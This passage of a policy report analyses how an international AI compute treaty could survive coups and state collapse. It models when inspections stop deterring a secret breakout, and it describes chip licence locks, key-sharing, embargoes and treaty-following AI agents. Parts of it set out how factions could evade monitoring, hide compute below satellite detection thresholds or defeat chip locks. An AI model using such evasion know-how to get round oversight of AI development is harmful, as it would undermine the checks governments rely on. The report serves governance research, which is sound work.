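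Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. The four months are meant for cases where a country outside the agreement catches up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. After five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties rejected them, they could agree to two more years or let the agreement end.

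The shorter term leaves less time for a government to fall. At the illustrative rate of 1 percent per party per year, two parties would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one break in five years and a 45 percent chance in thirty. But Finke expects all of NATO and China to sign, and with 33 parties the five-year chance would be 81 percent. The true figure is probably well below that for stable, rich members.

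Finke's survey of older treaties includes a useful rule from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If a withdrawing country is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A similar clause in an AI agreement could stop one side in a civil war from using the fighting to escape its obligations. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so the rule is untested on governments with much to gain by leaving.

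### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan's model explains why an agreement that deters cheating on its first day may not deter it two years later. The model's two paused countries are six months apart, close to the seven-month gap Finke cites between the United States and China. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances both by copying what the leader already knows and by doing its own research.

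Copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. As the follower approaches the leader's frozen position, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own research, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months. But the follower's research capacity doubles every year as it installs more chips, so the time it needs to close the gap keeps falling, although the visible gap stays the same.

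Inspectors have to detect cheating within that shrinking window. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and an undetected breakout 3.2. A 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to make a breakout no better than cooperation, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. If the window halves, inspectors need about twice as much monitoring to keep the same chance of detection.

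Each country will spend on monitoring at most what it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At the assumed cost, this covers enough monitoring if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that at least one country would rather race.

| What changes in Gan's example | Shortest window that still works | Last month the pause can hold |
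|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| The leader takes one month to restart development | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart development | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and therefore worth more, without making a breakout more attractive. The 31.8-month figure is partly a result of how Gan set up the example. The pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. All the dates count from the start of the pause, which under Plan A would be 2035, six years after signing. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any of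 these periods.

The dates also depend heavily on the follower's strength. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the basic monitoring cost the pause would fail from the start. The more reliable general result is that the same inspection regime protects less each year if compute keeps growing and monitoring does not get cheaper.

### A year of turmoil

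Gan does not model the fall of a government, but the figures show what a long break in inspections could lead to. Suppose a coup in the follower country keeps inspectors out for a year, the new rulers start a secret programme immediately, and the leading country waits to see what happens.

| Month of the pause when the coup happens | Time the follower needs | How long before the inspectors return it reaches the frontier |
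|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.8 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 3.4 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 4.9 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.3 months |

Serious turmoil would probably slow the programme. Gan estimates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the first catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which offers little protection. A civil war that scattered the engineers and cut the power could stop the work entirely. A quick, orderly coup is therefore the greater danger, because the data centres would keep running after the inspectors left.

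Turmoil in the leading country would also shorten the window in which a pause is workable. The leader's ability to restart its own development deters cheating, but a government fighting for survival might need months to restart it. In Gan's basic example, a delay of just over five months makes the pause unworkable from the first day. The follower would then have a reason to cheat even if its own government were stable.

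New rulers may also value control over advanced AI differently. Gan assigns it a value of 4 and assigns 1 to surviving without it. If a new regime in the follower country valued control at 8 and nothing else changed, Gan's formulas would require a window of about 12.5 months, but the longest available is 12. A change in ambition could therefore undo the agreement even if inspections continued without interruption.

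In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's paused systems, but the leader still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6. A year without inspectors would be disastrous only if the new regime could use a temporary lead, for example in a war or to protect itself from a countercoup.

### Two governments and one treaty seat

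Suppose a country is a party to the If Anyone Builds It treaty, but the officers who seized power there in year four have signed nothing themselves. They hold the capital and most of the data centres. A minister who escaped arrest has reached the province whose governor refused to recognise the officers. The minister and the governor proclaim a government there and control the country's largest cluster of covered chips.

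Both governments claim to speak for the state, which is still bound by the treaty. On the first day the officers send the treaty's agency 12 months' notice of withdrawal. The next morning the minister writes to cancel the notice. Article XV does not settle which letter counts, so the agency or the other parties would have to choose.

In a similar case, Nicolás Maduro's government gave notice in April 2017 that Venezuela would leave the Organization of American States in two years. Before the notice expired, Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom many governments recognised as president, wrote to withdraw it. The organisation seated Guaidó's envoy and went on treating Venezuela as a member, while Maduro's government insisted that it had left. Whether Venezuela was still a member made little practical difference, because the organisation had no inspectors there who could lose access.

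In the AI case, either answer would cause trouble. If the agency accepts the officers' notice, the country must hand over or disable all its covered chips, including those in a cluster the officers cannot reach. If it accepts the minister's letter, the officers remain bound by a treaty they reject and breach it as soon as they bar inspectors. The officers would also regard any inspectors already in their data centres as allies of their rival.

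Recognition could still be a useful bargaining tool. The minister needs foreign support and could offer immediate access to the largest cluster, much as Libya's rebels disclosed Gaddafi's shells. The other power would be tempted to recognise whichever side gave it access first. But the minister might also invite it to attack the data centres in the capital, and a dispute about chips would then become foreign intervention in a civil war.

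Changing the treaty to deal with the crisis would be nearly impossible. Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty requires every party to accept an amendment. If the Executive Council recommends one, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a rejection letter from either rival government could again raise the question of which one represents the state. A majority of the council can change technical definitions and methods without an amendment. In the version by Scher and colleagues, however, the council's only initial members are the United States and China. If one of them had two governments, the other could not form a majority until it had decided whose representative to seat.

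Finke's proposal would leave less time for this argument only because the agreement would end sooner. The officers could withdraw on four months' notice, or wait for its five-year term to expire about a year after the coup. The parties would have to agree to any extension, and both governments would claim the right to refuse.

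## Mechanisms that keep working when a signatory government does not

Safeguards meant to protect an AI agreement during a coup or break-up have to be in place beforehand, because two rival governments can hardly amend a treaty when each claims to be the party that signed it. The options range from treaty clauses to locks built into the chips. They differ most in how much they depend on the cooperation of whoever controls the data centres afterwards.

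### What a collapse would release

If a state with a large AI industry fell apart, it could lose control of its chips, its chip factories, its best researchers and the weights of its trained models (the billions of numbers that training produces). When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the equivalent worry was nuclear warheads, which were hard to steal and expensive to keep.

| | Copying | Moving | Hiding | Upkeep |
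|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Needs bomb material and a weapons plant | Guarded lorry or train | Easy once out of its bunker | Specialists must replace parts that decay |
| AI chip | Needs an advanced factory | Ordinary lorry | Easy in hundreds, hard in tens of thousands | Power and cooling |
| Chip factory | Takes years and imported machines | Practically impossible | Very hard | Constant supplies, spare parts and service engineers |
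| Model weights | Perfect copy within hours | A few drives, or a network cable | Almost impossible to find | None, though newer models overtake them |
| Researcher | Can teach others over months or years | Plane ticket | Easy alone, harder for a team | A salary, and chips to work with |

Model weights are the worst of these, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a thief might need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model. They suggest hardware that blocks the transfer of weights to any device outside an approved group, which would have to be in place before the crisis.

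Large groups of chips are easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. But 1,000 H100s running at top speed would draw only about 1 megawatt and reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in under twelve days. A faction that took one percent of a 100,000-chip stock could therefore break the cap from an ordinary warehouse.

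Registers have gaps even when governments are functioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Some of the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

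### Clauses, inspectors and foreign hosts

A successor clause is the easiest protection to add. It cannot bind a state that does not yet exist, but it can commit the existing parties to offer any new state holding covered chips a seat, a share of the old national limit and its own inspection rights as soon as that state signs a one-page acceptance. The agreement would apply provisionally from that signature, before any parliament voted. The Lisbon Protocol and the 1992 agreement to apply the CFE Treaty provisionally served a similar purpose, but diplomats had to negotiate both after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

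On the day itself, the clause only tells everyone what to offer. It could also let inspectors deal with whoever controls a data centre without recognising them as the government, which would help with the governor in the year-four example. A successor that wants to keep its chips unrestricted won't sign, or will sign and later drop provisional application, as Iran did with its Additional Protocol. Because successors can refuse or withdraw in this way, the clause barely limits sovereignty.

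To keep working when a signatory government does not, a standing inspectorate needs staff on its own payroll, a cash reserve and copies of its records outside every host country. The observers in Sinai had a cash reserve, and the OPCW had records that later helped in Syria. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI chips on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rated physical inspection "currently deployable".

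After a coup, inspectors may be the only people in a chip facility who are still sure whom they work for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cutting the power at a single point can stop every chip in a facility, though they treat this as a last resort. Inspectors with access to the switch could use it before leaving, but the new rulers could restore the power an hour later. Inspectors also depend on the guards to let them in, and Iran has shown how long a government can keep them out. Even without access to the switch, they would intrude substantially on a country's sovereignty, because foreigners would work permanently in some of its most valuable buildings. I doubt that either great power would give them the switch as well.

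A third option keeps the chips out of the country. A government would own or rent them in a data centre on neutral territory and use them over a network. After a coup, the host could keep serving hospitals and universities while refusing large training runs, and the coup's leaders would have no data centre to seize. For nuclear fuel, the IAEA already owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium stored at a plant in Kazakhstan.

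The dispute over Venezuela's gold is a closer parallel for a disputed succession. While Maduro and Guaidó both claimed the presidency, rival boards of the country's central bank claimed about 31 tonnes of gold in the Bank of England's vaults. The gold stayed in London for years while the courts considered who could speak for the bank. Chips lose value much faster than gold, so freezing them for that long would amount to confiscation.

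*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a smaller version, a data centre in a neutral country where both sides could re-run samples of each other's computing work to check their declarations. Neither side could easily trust the chips, because any company in the supply chain might have built in a secret way to control or spy on them. Gaining that trust might take years of joint work. The host government could also fall or give in to a stronger neighbour. A great power would be very unlikely to move its main AI capacity abroad, but a smaller country that already rents computing from foreign companies would give up much less by doing so.

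### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its housing that reports on or limits the chip's use. The most important kind in a collapse is a licence that expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a pause button that would work even on chips already in use. Each chip would be licensed for a set number of operations, after which it would stop or slow severely until an outside authority approved more.

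*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority signs it with a secret key, and the signature is the licence. The block checks the signature using a matching public key built into the circuit, then adds to its stored allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's basic work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

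The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence. The lock is hard to bypass because an attacker has to defeat most of its many blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions in processors they already have. The closest military parallel is the Soviet missiles left in Ukraine, whose launch codes stayed in Moscow.

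When a government falls, licensed data centres keep running normally until they use up their allowances. But in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a blackout during the fighting could stop a data centre at once. If inspectors cut the power as they left, the chips would need new licences before they would work again.

If one government holds the signing key, it can switch off everyone else's chips. Cryptographers can instead divide the key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can sign together but two cannot. An attacker would then have to steal three shares, and one missing holder would not stop renewals. Nobody has built such a system for AI chips. Ansari calls it speculative and lists, among the unsolved problems, what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

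### 100,000 chips and five keys

Suppose a federation has signed the compute cap and holds 100,000 covered chips, each as fast as an H100. Every chip needs a new licence every 90 days, signed by three of five keyholders. The keyholders are the federation, the other great power, a chip-making country, a neutral country and the treaty's inspectorate. The federation then splits into three. The West has the old capital and 50,000 chips, the East has 30,000 and the South has 20,000. Renewal dates are spread evenly, so about 1,100 chips come up for renewal each day.

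| Keyholders lost | Keys left | Further refusals that stop renewal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Normal running |
| One | 4 | 2 | Renewals continue if three of the four agree |
| Two | 3 | 1 | Each remaining keyholder has a veto |
| Three | 2 | None needed | Nobody can renew, and every chip stops within 90 days |

When the federation falls, one key is lost, but the system still works. A second could be lost if the inspectorate had its headquarters and its only key in the federation's capital. Losing a third would stop the federation's chips, but that would probably take a wider war. If the other power's chips depended on the same five keys, they would stop too, even though its government had not fallen. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries, though a faction could steal any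 of them.

The four remaining keyholders can treat the successor states differently because each chip has its own licence. They could renew licences for the South, which has let inspectors back in, and refuse the East until it does the same. No clause or supply embargo could reward cooperation so precisely. The successor states would also have a reason to cooperate within weeks, while their chips still worked.

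The 90-day licence period is a serious weakness, though. If all renewals stopped, half the chips would still be running on day 45. Before the last chip stopped, the 100,000 chips could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations at top speed, enough for some 390 training runs at the compute ceiling. The South alone could complete one in about 14 hours. Weekly licences would reduce the total to about 30 runs and daily ones to about four, but shorter licences would leave less time to repair communications or find an official who could still sign.

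It would be better for the chips to block forbidden training runs even while their licences are valid. Aarne and Petrie propose a separate processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that enforces rules agreed between governments. Whoever inherits the chips could then use them only for permitted work in the 90 days before the licences expire. Such rules are difficult to write, since a chip would have to detect from technical signs alone that it was part of a forbidden run spread across thousands of others.

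Now suppose the West finds the federation's key in the old capital, and the East announces that a fleeing official brought it a copy. The chips can verify a signature, but not whether the person signing represents a government. Two copies of one key still count as one signature, so neither side gains an extra vote. But either side can now approve a licence over the other's objection, so neither can block one on its own by refusing to sign. With two more signatures, the chips will run.

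The other four keyholders could sign without the fifth key, but they would also want to cancel it. In Petrie's main design the public keys are fixed in the circuit, so nobody could cancel one on chips already built. If the chips instead checked a single public key and the parties held shares of its secret half, three of the holders could issue new shares that did not work with the old ones. They would also have to destroy their own old shares, because any three old shares would still work together.

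Giving each successor state its own key would be the worst solution, because the three new states would together have enough signatures to renew every licence without anyone else's approval. Four nuclear-armed successors to the Soviet Union would have created the same problem under the NPT. The treaty should therefore say in advance that the successors inherit a single key, and that they must either choose a holder or leave it unused.

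### Keys needed to run and keys needed to stop

The parties could reverse the system so that chips run until enough keyholders sign an order to stop. Governments would find this easier to accept, because a lost key could never shut down a hospital. But after a break in government, the new rulers could disconnect the data centre so that the order never arrived. Petrie rejects stop orders because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded and offline. Also, if three of five stop keys were lost, nobody could ever give the order.

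With keys needed to run, the number of signatures matters just as much.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips | Can a junta with one seized key keep its chips running alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 1 | No |

To protect against abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips run with a signature from any one of several major states, so that nobody's chips can be stopped unless all of those states agree. This would reassure governments in calm times, but it would fail after a coup in one of those states, because the officers could keep their chips running with their own country's key. Requiring signatures from all of the states has the opposite fault, because the collapse of one government would stop everyone's chips.

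For changes to the rules, as opposed to licences, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every approver's signature. New rules would expire after, say, three months, but a majority could extend them. If one approver had no government, the parties could not change the rules, but they could keep extending the old ones until the crisis ended. If too few approvers remained to form a majority, the chips would revert to a basic mode that allowed small clusters to run anything and larger ones to run models already approved as safe. Extensions could keep a compute cap in place through a long period without a government, but the cap would weaken as algorithms improved because the parties could not lower it.

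### Cutting off supplies and paying people

Governments that host the main suppliers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment could agree to stop shipments automatically to any signatory that barred inspectors. The embargo would need no cooperation from that country's new rulers, and few countries can make advanced AI chips without foreign help. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. American export controls on China since 2022 have shown that governments can run such an embargo, though smugglers have evaded the controls.

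The embargo would not affect chips already delivered. In Gan's model, an embargo that immediately stopped a cheating follower's compute growth would delay its catch-up by about three months at the start of a pause, but by less than one month two years into it. An embargo would matter more in a long crisis, when factories began to run short of parts and service engineers.

A supplier's government could also fall, and a coup or invasion in Taiwan would endanger the whole arrangement. Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone. Almost all the loss of sovereignty would fall on the countries that buy chips, which would have to trust suppliers not to use the embargo for other purposes.

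A standing fund would work by persuasion, and would need money set aside in advance and authority to spend it within days to pay guards, power the cameras, or buy and destroy chips. The Nunn-Lugar programme is the main precedent. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, buying all 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, nearly eight times that programme's first $400 million. Disabling them on site would cost far less, though the owners would still want compensation.

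The same fund could employ the federation's AI researchers. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Paying 1,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $500 million a year. Some would still leave for better offers and take their knowledge with them.

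The larger weakness is that a new regime may value working chips far above their price. Ukraine could not fire the warheads it sold, but the East's leaders could use their chips at once and might suspect that the price would rise if they waited. The purchases intrude little on sovereignty because sellers can refuse, but a poor new state might still resent rich neighbours who bought its best equipment and hired its best engineers in its first month.

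### AI agents that obey the treaty

Governments increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks from a general instruction. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build theirs to obey orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If such agents scheduled the work in the officers' data centres, they would refuse to start a forbidden run or falsify a report, whoever gave the order. The article also suggests that states could agree to bar their agents from supporting coups. This is the only one of the seven mechanisms that might prevent the government's fall.

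AI companies already train their models on written principles, and the article mentions a military model, Scale AI's Defense Llama, whose training data included the laws of war. But those companies want their models to keep the principles, whereas the officers would want the agents to drop them. The officers could retrain the agents or replace them with others that had no such limits. The original agents' limits would last only if something else, such as licensed chips, controlled which models could run.

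The treaty would also need to specify whose orders an agent should obey if the officers and the escaped minister both gave orders in the state's name. The article covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later, although companies carry out most large training runs. It also notes remaining technical, legal and political hurdles. Governments might accept less intrusive inspection in return for using such agents, which could limit their sovereignty less than having foreign staff in the building. However, they would still be giving much of the work of government to systems that could lawfully disobey them.

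### Foreign off switches and the chips of 2026

Governments are already suspicious of locks in chips. In the summer of 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). The licence system would openly give foreigners part of the power that China had objected to. Ansari thinks this political objection is a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than the engineering.

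The arrangement might be tolerable because each great power would hold a key, be subject to the same locks, and be able to help build them. Aarne and Petrie describe devices with two security processors, one from each bloc, that shut down if their outputs disagree. A state could then trust the device without trusting the other side's half. That works for two blocs that distrust each other, but a small country would have to hope that they did not collude.

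A remaining power could also abuse the system after a collapse. Once two keys had gone, the other great power could withhold the East's licences until the East granted it a naval base or cancelled a debt. Governments have used weaker leverage to seek smaller concessions. The treaty could limit this by making renewal automatic for any successor state that admitted inspectors, and by requiring a majority to refuse it. Even then, a new state would have to negotiate while its computers' licences were running out. The fallback mode that Aarne and Petrie propose would at least keep basic services running.

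The locks would not hold forever, either. Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a private group with about a billion dollars, and treats a national government that has the chips as the harder case. Officers who had inherited a country's chip engineers would be in that position. Ansari argues that the locks should make tampering evident instead of impossible, the standard the IAEA applies to its seals. But evidence of tampering is useful only if someone can inspect the chip afterwards. In a country closed to inspectors, a lock helps only by causing a delay of however many months it takes to break. In Gan's model, a lock that held for six months would roughly double the time a follower needs to catch up two years into a pause.

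It would be more dangerous if a state secretly learned to defeat the locks on its own chips. It could then keep them running while refusing to sign licences for everyone else's, using the locks against other states. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem with their own proposal. It is a good reason to let a majority extend licences and to keep inspecting chips after the locks are in place.

The most immediate objection is that current chips largely lack these functions. Ansari judges that hardware off switches still need research and development. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes most ways of enforcing limits on chips as still being policy proposals, and a complete shutdown as too drastic a response to many threats.

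Location checks are much closer to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In 2025 Reuters reported that Google already tracked its own AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In late November 2026 Nvidia said it would make certain overseas cloud companies verify where its chips were (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). If a state collapsed, such checks would show whether chips had crossed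 a border, but only while the chips stayed connected.

In early December, Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Act permits alternatives to location signals, including periodic audits. The chip industry's American trade association had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it.

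Newsroom America reports that Foster also plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. That would be a step towards the locks in the example, but presumably under American control alone. Depending on the design, a break in government in Washington could then stop licensed chips in countries with stable governments.

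Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering and enforcement in hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they had started in December 2026, they would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement signed in 2029, as Plan A proposes, would therefore rely on inspectors, supply controls and money for at least its first three years, while most of the world's chips lacked the enforcement hardware.
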